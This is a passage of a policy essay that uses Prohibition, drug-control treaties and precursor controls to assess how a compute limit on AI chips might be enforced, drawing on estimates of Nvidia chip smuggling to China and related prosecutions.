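Even late in Prohibition, Americans seem to have drunk about a third less than before it, which supports Reuter and his colleagues. But as the pessimists would expect, the ban had lost roughly half its effect within several years, presumably because bootleggers and their customers got better at finding one another. This should worry anyone planning a compute limit that might have to last for decades, because good results in its first two years would be weak evidence that it would still work in its tenth.

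The lack of a jump after repeal is harder to interpret. If the ban had still been holding drinking down in 1933, drinking should have risen somewhat when it ended. But repeal came during the Depression, when few people had money to spare, and many counties stayed dry for years afterwards.

Other researchers have questioned how much of the original fall was due to the ban. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) examines deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes. The death rate had been declining slowly since 1908 and faster from about 1916, and by 1919, the year before the national ban began, it had almost reached its low point. Earlier writers had credited the ban with cutting the rate by as much as half, and it did average 7.3 deaths per 100,000 people during Prohibition, compared with 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997.

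Many states had banned alcohol before national Prohibition, but most of them were rural and their laws were often weak. Virginia let each resident import a quart of spirits every thirty days. Dills and Miron compared states, allowing for other influences, and estimated that the national ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10% to 20%. Federal measures against alcohol before 1920 may account for part of the earlier decline in these deaths, and defenders of Prohibition could fairly count those measures as part of the policy. Cirrhosis is also an imperfect guide to drinking. The liver can recover when a person stops drinking, while new cases may take years to kill, so the death rate could fall quickly after a ban and rise slowly after repeal.

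Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, went further and found that the ban had a modest effect and might even have increased drinking. He suggested that demand might not respond much to price, or that the ban made alcohol more attractive. The explanation that had some support in the data was that prices did not rise much because bootleggers could evade the law cheaply. An essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the economist Clark Warburton's estimate that alcohol purchases fell by 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30.

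Evidence on health supports the view that Prohibition still had an effect when it ended. In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks and Pendakur estimated the effect of legal alcohol by comparing counties that made different choices after repeal. Infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7% in dry counties next to them, which implies almost 27,000 additional infant deaths. In cities, however, repeal was associated with an 11.6% fall in deaths from accidents other than car crashes, according to Jacks (2020). This category includes poisoning, and bootleg liquor was often contaminated. Even so, the overall effect of repeal on public health was probably negative at first.

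Most of these estimates suggest that late in Prohibition people drank 10 to 40 percent less than they would have without the ban. That would be a respectable result for most public health measures, but it is much smaller than the reduction the ban seemed to have achieved in 1920.

### A chip smuggler's break-even point

The reasoning in "Risks and Prices" also gives a rough test of when smuggling AI chips stops paying. Suppose a smuggler buys a shipment for V dollars and resells it for more, with a resale premium of m written as a fraction, so that a 50% premium is 0.5. With probability p the authorities catch him. He then loses the shipment and suffers a punishment that he regards as equivalent to losing L dollars. His average profit is (1 − p)mV − p(V + L), which is zero when

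p = mV / (mV + V + L)

According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The markup varies by deal. One broker in its list sold chips worth about $180 million for $230 million, and another sold about $50 million worth for $103 million.

Suppose the shipment costs $3 million, enough for about 96 H100s at their 2025 price, and the punishment is equivalent to losing another $5 million. The smuggler then breaks even if the chance of being caught is about 16% at a 50% premium, or 27% at a 100% premium. A smuggler who expected to lose one shipment in five would profit only at the higher premium.

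A cocaine smuggler has much more room for error. He could buy $3 million worth of cocaine at the Colombian export price and sell it in Los Angeles for almost $24 million:

| Cargo bought for $3 million | Resale value | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at 1.5 times the legal price | $4.5 million | 16% |
| Chips at 2 times the legal price | $6 million | 27% |
| Cocaine, from Colombia to Los Angeles | about $24 million | 72% |

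Each row uses the same $5 million punishment, which is too lenient for more than a tonne of cocaine. But even if the punishment were ten times as severe, the cocaine smuggler could still break even with a 28% chance of being caught.

Seizures near the source matter for chips, though they hardly matter for drugs, because a chip smuggler first has to pay the manufacturer's full price. A kilogram of drugs seized in Colombia costs traffickers 2% of its street price to replace. A seized H100 costs the smuggler about $31,000, which is between half and two thirds of what his customer would have paid.

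The formula overstates the profit from smuggling because it ignores the cost of shell companies, false documents and bribes. But it also assumes that the police catch the shipment before the buyer pays, which makes policing look more effective than it is. If they discover the deal afterwards, the smuggler already has his profit and only the punishment deters him, so the break-even probability rises to mV/L, or 30% and 60% in the two examples. Epoch AI points out that discovering a deal is easier than stopping it, since one arrest can reveal many earlier shipments. Its central guess is that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, but some of those discoveries were made by journalists and led to no punishment. Reselling the chips inside China is also legal, so the last seller in the chain runs little risk.

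A premium of 50% to 100% on smuggled chips would not by itself shrink the trade very much. If buyers were as insensitive to price as cocaine users may be, with an elasticity of −0.5, they would buy 18% to 29% fewer chips than at the legal price. No one has measured how they respond to price. Any larger reduction would have to come from the difficulty of finding thousands of chips at any price.

### Whether a smaller trade is small enough

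Erich Grunewald judged in 2026 that smuggling is a large problem but has not made the chip controls ineffective. Epoch AI's figures fit both points. It estimates that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 supplied roughly a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3% of the world's. Epoch AI modelled part of its estimate on one that Grunewald made with Tim Fist in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, and smuggling could be more than twice as large as its central figure. The resale premium also suggests that the controls have some effect.

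Shrinking the trade may be good enough for export controls, which are meant to slow a competitor, but a compute limit intended to prevent extinction is more demanding. A drug ban that halves consumption prevents a good deal of harm, because harm rises roughly with use. With AI, a single illegal training run might do all the damage that the limit was meant to prevent. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e have reached China illegally. If far better policing had stopped 99% of them, 6,600 would still have got through. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100e in one place could reach the prohibited training size in 12 days.

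Police who cannot stop a trade may still be able to keep each participant's operation small. Cocaine dealers hold little stock at the point of sale because holding more is too risky. If operators of illegal clusters were equally afraid of discovery and kept to about 100 H100e each, a run of the prohibited size would take 117 days, and investigators would have that long to find them.

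## The view that control of the source decides the outcome

The third view is that a high enough price will attract suppliers of some banned goods but not others, whereas both views above assume it always will. Thousands of farmers can grow coca, and a chemist with ordinary equipment can make methamphetamine, so police who close one producer soon face another. But if only a few legal companies can make something, a government can license them, count what they produce, and threaten a business worth more to its owners than any bribe. Illegal sellers then depend on diverting legal supplies, because they cannot make the good themselves.

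Suppose that thefts from licensed factories are the only source of a banned drug, and that better security cuts them by nine tenths. If the elasticity of demand is −0.5, the street price would have to rise a hundredfold for demand to fall to the remaining supply. In the model of Becker and colleagues, such a price would attract new producers. Here it cannot, but it gives every warehouse worker and licensing official a much stronger reason to steal or take a bribe. A ban of this type should therefore produce a small black market with very high prices, and it relies on the honesty of a fairly small number of people.

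The Single Convention is a good test of this view because it covers both a legal and an illegal trade in closely related drugs. Chemists make heroin from morphine, which comes from the opium poppy. Officials keep accounts of the legal trade, and police pursue the illegal one.

### Keeping accounts of legal morphine

Governments send these accounts to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of thirteen people elected by the UN Economic and Social Council. The Convention, as amended in 1972, sets out the procedure.

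The system starts with the forecasts that each government must send the Board every year under Article 19. A government estimates how much of each drug it will need for patients and research, how much its factories will turn into other drugs, and how much it plans to have in stock on 31 December. It must also explain how it arrived at the figures. Under Article 12, the Board can question an estimate but can't change it without the government's consent, although it may publish its own figure if the two disagree. If a government sends no estimate, the Board sets one itself, even for countries outside the Convention. In 2024 the Board approved more than 3,800 estimates and set 380, according to the INCB (2025). A government must keep within its total, but if it runs short during the year it can file a supplementary estimate with its reasons.

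Article 20 then requires each government to report what actually happened, including how much its companies made, used, imported and exported, how much its police seized, and how much was left in stock. Most of these reports are due by the following June. Import and export figures are due every quarter. The seller's and buyer's governments both report, so the Board can compare their figures.

Article 21 limits the amount of a drug that a country may make and import in a year to the sum of what it legally consumed, turned into other drugs, exported, added to its planned stock and bought for special government purposes.

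Article 31 covers individual shipments. The importer gets a certificate from its government, and the exporter must show this certificate to its own government to get an export authorisation. The authorisation names the drug, the quantity, both companies and the permitted dates. One copy travels with the goods, and another goes to the importing government, which sends it back marked with the amount that arrived. Customs officers must hold any shipment that has no authorisation.

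An invented country can show how the rules fit together. Its health ministry expects patients to need 400 kg of morphine next year and a factory to turn 500 kg into codeine. It has 150 kg in stock and wants 200 kg by the end of the year. Its total estimate is therefore 400 + 500 + 50 = 950 kg. The year then turns out as follows:

| Morphine | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| In stock on 1 January | 150 |
| Made in the country | 700 |
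| Imported | 400 |
| Used by patients | 380 |
| Turned into codeine | 500 |
| Exported | 100 |
| Should be in stock on 31 December | 270 |

The ceiling under Article 21 is 380 + 500 + 100 + 50 = 1,030 kg. The country made and imported 1,100 kg, so it has 70 kg in its storerooms on top of the planned 200. This excess is deducted from the amount it may make or import the next year. Foreign suppliers' shipments are also limited, to 1,050 kg (the estimate plus the country's own exports). If the shipments had exceeded this limit, the Board could have alerted the suppliers' governments, which would have had to stop authorising exports for the rest of the year unless a new estimate justified more or the exports were essential for treating the sick.

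Theft would show in the last line of the table. If officials counted only 240 kg in the storerooms, 30 kg would be missing and the Board could ask the government to explain. But the accounts cover only drugs that a licensed company made and someone recorded, so heroin from a hidden laboratory never enters them. They also don't show whether the 380 kg that doctors prescribed went to people in pain.

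### How much leaks out

The INCB thinks the system works well. In *Effectiveness of the International Drug Control Treaties* (1995), it wrote that the amount of narcotic drugs it knew had been diverted from legal manufacture and trade between 1980 and 1992 was negligible compared with the volume of legal international trade. Within countries, it knew only of occasional thefts and disappearances. It gave much of the credit to the estimates, to permits and records at every stage, and to governments outside the treaty following the same rules. In the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), it still describes diversion as "very low".

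The Board is judging its own work here, and its figures come from governments. A country's accounts might look perfect even if officials were selling morphine illegally and altering the books. The behaviour of traffickers is better evidence. Factory-made opioids are pure and consistent, and anyone who could easily buy them in bulk from a corrupt warehouse would have little reason to finance poppy fields and hidden laboratories. Diversion was the main source of illegal drugs before the modern system existed, but it has since become a minor source in the opiate trade. Traffickers who could no longer get legal morphine turned to illegal poppies, so the trade continued.

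The looser 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances offers a rough comparison. The 1995 review found that drugs in its Schedules III and IV were still leaking "in large quantities". Several governments had not yet applied the extra controls the Board had recommended for these drugs. Leaks of Schedule II drugs had fallen sharply, which the Board attributed largely to governments everywhere adopting the controls it had recommended for them. The Board now assesses national needs for psychotropic drugs every year, and in 2026 it said that their diversion had virtually stopped. Leaks fell as controls spread, though other changes, such as doctors prescribing fewer of these drugs, may have contributed.

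Tramadol, a painkiller that the conventions do not list, is a recent example of what can happen without such rules. The INCB reported that 22 of 54 African countries saw non-medical use of the drug between 2015 and 2019, and it traced the problem to legal medicines. Some of the illegal tablets are fakes, so not all of them were diverted from legal supply.

Tight control also harms legal users. The INCB (2026) reports that people in North America and Europe use most of the world's morphine, though there is enough raw material for everyone. It suggests that some poorer countries' estimates are lower than what their patients need. A government that fears addiction more than untreated pain can comply fully with the Convention and still leave its hospitals short of morphine.

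### A licensed system that leaked

The American opioid crisis is a serious counterexample, because it began with drugs that licensed companies made and licensed pharmacists sold. American controls were stricter than the treaty's. The Drug Enforcement Administration registers every manufacturer, wholesaler, pharmacy and prescriber. It sets yearly production quotas for the most tightly controlled drugs, and it requires manufacturers and wholesalers to report their shipments. Sales of prescription opioids still quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Deaths involving them rose about as fast.

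The government had good records of pill shipments. In 2019 the *Washington Post* analysed the DEA's shipment database and counted about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills delivered to American pharmacies and other dispensers between 2006 and 2012. The reporter Eric Eyre found in 2016 that wholesalers had sent almost nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

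The quota did not restrain production because the DEA set it by estimating medical need, which it judged largely from what doctors were prescribing, so more prescriptions justified more production. The Justice Department's Inspector General (2019), in *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control the Diversion of Opioids*, found that the DEA had more than quadrupled the oxycodone quota between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were climbing. The treaty did not restrain production either, since the American government wrote its own estimate and the INCB could not change it without American consent. In terms of the morphine table, the diverted drugs were counted as supplied to patients, so the sums still balanced. Some doctors sold prescriptions, but more of the pills reached users through careless prescribing, or from friends and relatives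 who had some left over.

A later cut in the supply did harm. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, replaced it with a version that is hard to crush and inject. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common misuse of the old version had been. Heroin deaths then rose fastest where misuse had been highest, and deaths from fentanyl followed.

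Control of the source can stop goods from leaving a factory without a licence, but it does much less to prevent misuse by licence holders. Under a treaty on AI computing, the equivalent would be an approved data centre whose operator describes a banned training run as permitted work. Scher and colleagues propose putting inspectors inside the data centre. Drug regulators do not watch doctors write prescriptions, and could hardly start without intruding on every patient.

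### Two attempts to cut off the source

Methaqualone, a sedative that Americans knew as Quaalude, is the favourite success story of people who believe in source control. It was among the most popular illegal drugs in the United States around 1980. Traffickers in Colombia pressed most of the street tablets from powder that they bought from legal factories in Europe and Asia. Gene Haislip, who ran the DEA's diversion office, visited the countries with these factories and persuaded their governments to stop the sales. The last American manufacturer stopped making the drug in 1983, and Congress banned it entirely the next year. By the later 1980s it had almost vanished from American streets. Steve Suo tells the story in *Unnecessary Epidemic*, his 2004 series for the Portland newspaper the *Oregonian*.

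The methaqualone case is less conclusive than it sounds, because no one has separated the effect of the factory closures from that of a change in fashion or a move to other sedatives. Clandestine laboratories have supplied a large market in South Africa for decades, and the INCB still lists the drug among those in demand in parts of Africa. Chemists could presumably have supplied Americans too, if enough Americans had still wanted it.

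Economists have measured the methamphetamine case much better. In the early 1990s, makers of the drug mostly used one of two precursor chemicals, ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold and asthma remedies. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two companies that had been supplying more than half of the precursors in the American trade. Because the closures were sudden, *The War on Drugs* (Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, 2009) could treat them as an experiment and look for a break in monthly figures on drug prices and purity, on hospital and treatment admissions in California, and on drug tests of people under arrest.

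After the closures, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines dropped by half, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia had no unaffected states for comparison, because the closures affected the whole country, but it is hard to think of another event that could have caused these changes within a few months. However, the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had almost recovered within eighteen. Property and violent crime did not fall noticeably in the meantime.

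The difference seems to come mainly from how much legal demand each product had. Doctors could do without methaqualone, so governments could end the legal trade and leave nothing to divert. Millions of people took ephedrine and pseudoephedrine for colds, so factories kept making them, and illegal makers who lost two suppliers could look for others. Suo reports that Haislip had wanted to treat ephedrine as he had treated methaqualone. The drug industry objected, and the law Congress passed in 1988 exempted finished tablets, which traffickers then bought in bulk.

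Methamphetamine makers can also switch precursors. The INCB describes laboratories in Nigeria and South Africa that have used ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and a different chemical, P-2-P. It admits that governments cannot list new precursors as fast as traffickers adopt them, and it expects traffickers to use AI to find more. Controls on precursors still do some good. In March 2025 governments used one of the Board's notification systems to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor that the 1988 treaty had covered for only three months. That was enough to make 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The INCB cites an estimate that 3 to 5 tons of fentanyl would have met the whole American demand for illegal opioids in 2016. But because the market needs so little raw material, small shipments that get past the controls can be enough to supply it.

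Cutting off a source therefore limits supply for about as long as sellers need to open another. This took between four and eighteen months for methamphetamine and would probably take many years for AI chips.

### Who can make an AI chip

In an AI chip, the fast memory sits in stacks beside the processor, or logic die. A factory prints the logic on silicon in features a few billionths of a metre across, and another production step joins it to the memory with thousands of tiny wires, which engineers call advanced packaging. Very few companies can do any of this at the leading edge. The following table draws on Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and on Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce an AI treaty:

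| What it takes | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of it |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC dominates, with no rival of similar scale or yield |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features | ASML, in the Netherlands, and nobody else |

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own AI chips, but TSMC makes them. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are particularly useful points of control because few other products need much of either. Epoch AI estimates that those four companies used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and TSMC-type advanced packaging in 2025, measured by value. TSMC's logic factories also make phone chips, so an inspector there would have to sort through many more irrelevant chips.

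Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory judge that nobody could build a covert factory for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to hold for some years. One of ASML's chipmaking machines weighs 165 tons, and a smuggler who obtained one would still need many other machines that are almost as specialised, engineers to run them, and a source of memory. The nearest equivalent to a hidden drug laboratory would be a secret state project on the scale of a weapons programme, which a criminal gang could hardly attempt. A black market in advanced chips must therefore depend on chips diverted from legal supply, at least for now.

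Regulators could keep accounts of chips as the INCB does of morphine. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend that governments track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building, refuse transfers anywhere else, and halt production at any factory they cannot track. Inspectors could check the totals by counting parts. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has eight stacks of memory, so if the memory makers delivered eight million stacks for it and the packaging plant reported 900,000 finished chips, 800,000 stacks should be left over. If they were missing, as many as 100,000 chips might have left the plant unrecorded. This calculation ignores broken parts, which a real inspector would have to count.

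Chips are in one respect easier to account for than morphine, because they last. Once a patient has used a dose, no inspector can check where it went, but a chip can still be counted a year later. This durability also makes a single theft more serious, since a stolen chip can go on working for years.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The simple method is for inspectors to count the chips and install cameras. The more ambitious one is to build chips that answer signals from servers at known locations. The reply time would limit how far away a chip could be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before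 governments could rely on this method. Inspections and camera monitoring could start at once if governments let inspectors in.

These controls would weaken if a dangerous system could be built with less computing, because stealing enough chips in transit would get easier. Koopmanschap and Barten add that simpler factories might then be enough, which would make covert factories possible, though even those would be larger and easier to find than the hidden clusters they supplied. Their analysis also leaves out the graphics cards that companies sell to gamers by the million, which can do some of the same work.

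### Chips that already exist

Controlling the source does not affect chips that have already been shipped. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that between hundreds of thousands and several million of these have no known owner. Police would have to find any that nobody declared.

One reply is that the old stock soon becomes unimportant. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power that companies add each quarter is doubling every nine months. If that continued, the chips sold up to a given date would make up half of the world's total computing power nine months later and about 6% after three years. The shrinking share helps export controls but not a compute limit, because an illegal training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the total they represent. If a treaty also slowed or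 stopped chip production, the share would shrink slowly or not at all.

Epoch AI found that leading chip designs typically stop appearing in the most advanced AI systems about four years after their release. Newer chips replace them because they do the same work for less money and electricity, but a developer who cannot buy new chips legally may well accept the extra cost of using old ones. Afghan traffickers' opium stockpiles also outlasted the harvest, but users are steadily consuming them. The threat from undeclared chips would decline only as the chips broke down, and their owners could delay that by keeping some for spare parts.

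### Chinese production

The other gap is that China has begun to make its own AI chips. Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs the Ascend line, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is taking over its production from foreign factories. SMIC has no EUV machines and uses an older type of lithography. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC's latest. ASML's monopoly therefore limits how good China's chips can be but doesn't prevent China from making them.

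Huawei's output of AI chips is growing fast from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output should be equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would supply less than 4% as much computing power. Memory limits Huawei's production. About a third of its chips for 2026 depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, Epoch AI thinks its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

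Much of this second source therefore still depends on the first. When engineers took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Diversion involves parts as well as finished chips, and controls on finished chips alone would miss the parts.

Even a share below 4% is far more than a compute limit can allow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. At the pace Scher and colleagues assumed for their draft treaty, the site could complete a training run of the prohibited size in less than four hours.

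Whether Chinese chip production would be a failure of source control depends on whether China joined a treaty. If it did, SMIC and the Chinese memory makers would be a few more licensed factories, large and easy to find, and their government would have promised to count their output. If it stayed out, the rest of the world could count every chip made in Taiwan and a large legal producer would still be outside the system. The import certificates of 1925 had the same weakness with countries that stayed outside the treaty.

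## What chip smuggling to China shows so far

Smuggling of AI chips into China is the only large black market in AI hardware on record. It is about four years old, and nobody reports its volume. Most of what outsiders know comes from indictments, news investigations and customs statistics, each of which covers a different part of the trade.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It estimated the flow at two points, first when chips leave the legal supply chain outside China and then when someone sells them or hands them over inside China, and checked whether the totals roughly agreed.

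Epoch AI's diversion count starts from twelve cases in which prosecutors or reporters alleged that chips were diverted in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100e in all. Two cases make up nine tenths of that total: servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and chips that Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, imported from Nvidia (111,000). Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then divided the result by the detection rate, the share of the trade that authorities or journalists discover.

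No one has measured the share of smuggled chips that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, though a note to the same report puts the top of the interval at 60%. It based the median partly on research that found about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud come to light. Epoch AI considers these better guides than drug smuggling, which seems reasonable because a server sale leaves invoices, bank transfers and serial numbers. But the tax and fraud figures come from countries where the authorities can demand the records, and many of the records on smuggled chips are in China.

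The result depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. At a rate of 25%, the median estimate of 530,000 diverted H100e implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged H100e remained after the discounts. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million if authorities and journalists had found only 10% of the trade, or about 160,000 if they had found 80%.

The resale count does not depend on a detection rate, but it needs other guesses. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors for that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. Middle values of about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. The full model gives more because a few very large dealers raise the average. One reportedly sold almost $400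 million worth in three months of 2025. Epoch AI then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a broker. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged simulated results from the two counts, giving more weight to diversion, and got its median of 660,000 with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, the median is closer to the resale figure because both counts allow for some very large totals, and averaging pulls the median towards them. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two counts' errors are independent. But the counts overlap to some extent. Five of the twelve diversion cases, all small, also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro case. The real uncertainty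 is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

The median is about as much computing power as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total.

### Two other estimates

The model by Grunewald and Fist that Epoch AI followed came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In its published report, CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. This would have been about 10% of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, though the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which converts chips into H100e the same way as Epoch AI in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published an estimate by its analyst Aqib Zakaria in April 2025. Epoch AI compares the three as follows, with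 90% intervals in brackets:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

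The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers handled newer models. Its evidence was reporting that Nvidia's B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market in 2025. The agreement on numbers is weak support because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors from the same source. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

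### What customs records add

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on vendors or detection rates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI regards the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the ones in the Supermicro case, they would supply about 180,000 H100e, and this single route would account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

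That figure cannot be added to the others without a risk of double counting, because some of the Supermicro servers may have travelled through Malaysia. Smuggling may also not explain the whole gap, since countries often leave goods in transit out of their export figures and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. Still, the comparison shows how much this trade differs from the drug trade. Chinese customs officers have no reason to hide a server that is legal in China, whereas Colombian cocaine does not appear in the customs statistics of the countries that consume it.

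Documents provide direct evidence of a much smaller trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in trade data, worth about $13.4 million in total. Together, the purchases and shipments come to less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mention by name. The larger estimates rest mostly on inference, but the customs gap makes it hard to believe that the real volume is anywhere near as small as the documented one.

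Epoch AI estimates in its newer database of chip imports, introduced in October 2026, that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. The 10% figure is consistent with the estimate that smuggling supplied about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

### The prosecutions

By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to a joint statement of the Justice and Commerce Departments described in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Taiwan has brought its own case. The main ones are:

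| Case | What prosecutors allege | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 older A100 chips exported, two more shipments stopped | Charges against four people |
| Texas, December 2025 (Operation Gatekeeper) | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | Guilty pleas by one company and its owner, charges against two others |
| New York, March 2026 (Supermicro) | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company, at least $510 million of them diverted in about three weeks | Guilty plea by one broker, not-guilty plea by Supermicro's co-founder |
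| Georgia, March 2026 | Orders for 1,250 servers, none delivered | Charges against three people |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 74 servers smuggled, 56 seized | Charges against nine people |
| California, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers smuggled | One arrest |

Most of this is still only alleged. The largest amount a defendant has admitted to in court is in the Texas case. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million sent from China. Epoch AI's list includes 1,776 of the company's chips that, according to the plea deal, were believed to have reached China. At 2025 prices these were worth about $55 million, a third of the total the company exported or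 tried to export. They are less than 1% of the 282,000 H100 equivalents on the list.

The Supermicro case matters much more to the estimates. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. They allegedly used thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later tried to deceive Commerce Department inspectors the same way. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They give a figure for diversion only for three weeks from late April 2025, and it is about a fifth of that total. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China because, according to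 the indictment, most of the servers did.

*Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a broker has admitted breaking the export rules. His admission makes the outline of the case more credible but doesn't settle how many servers were involved. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating.

No one has been charged over Megaspeed, the other large entry on Epoch AI's list. Nvidia initially could not locate about 50,000 of the chips it had sold to the company. It later told Bloomberg that it had found them in separate warehouses, according to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit as *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and authorities in Singapore decided in early 2026 that they lacked the evidence to charge its founder. American investigators are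 still investigating the company, and Washington recently put it on a trade blacklist. If Nvidia did find all the chips, the total on Epoch AI's list would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100e. Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were diverted.

Taiwanese prosecutors describe an Nvidia manager as the core figure of a group that sent 74 servers to China and tried to send 56 more, which the coast guard seized in May 2026. All 130 contained Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The manager allegedly helped get the sale approved even though the buyer lacked the space to install the servers and the money came from China. He is charged with forgery and breach of trust and faces up to five years in prison.

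In the newest case, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company's owner, whom the Justice Department accuses of helping to smuggle servers with Nvidia components.

### Discovery without seizure

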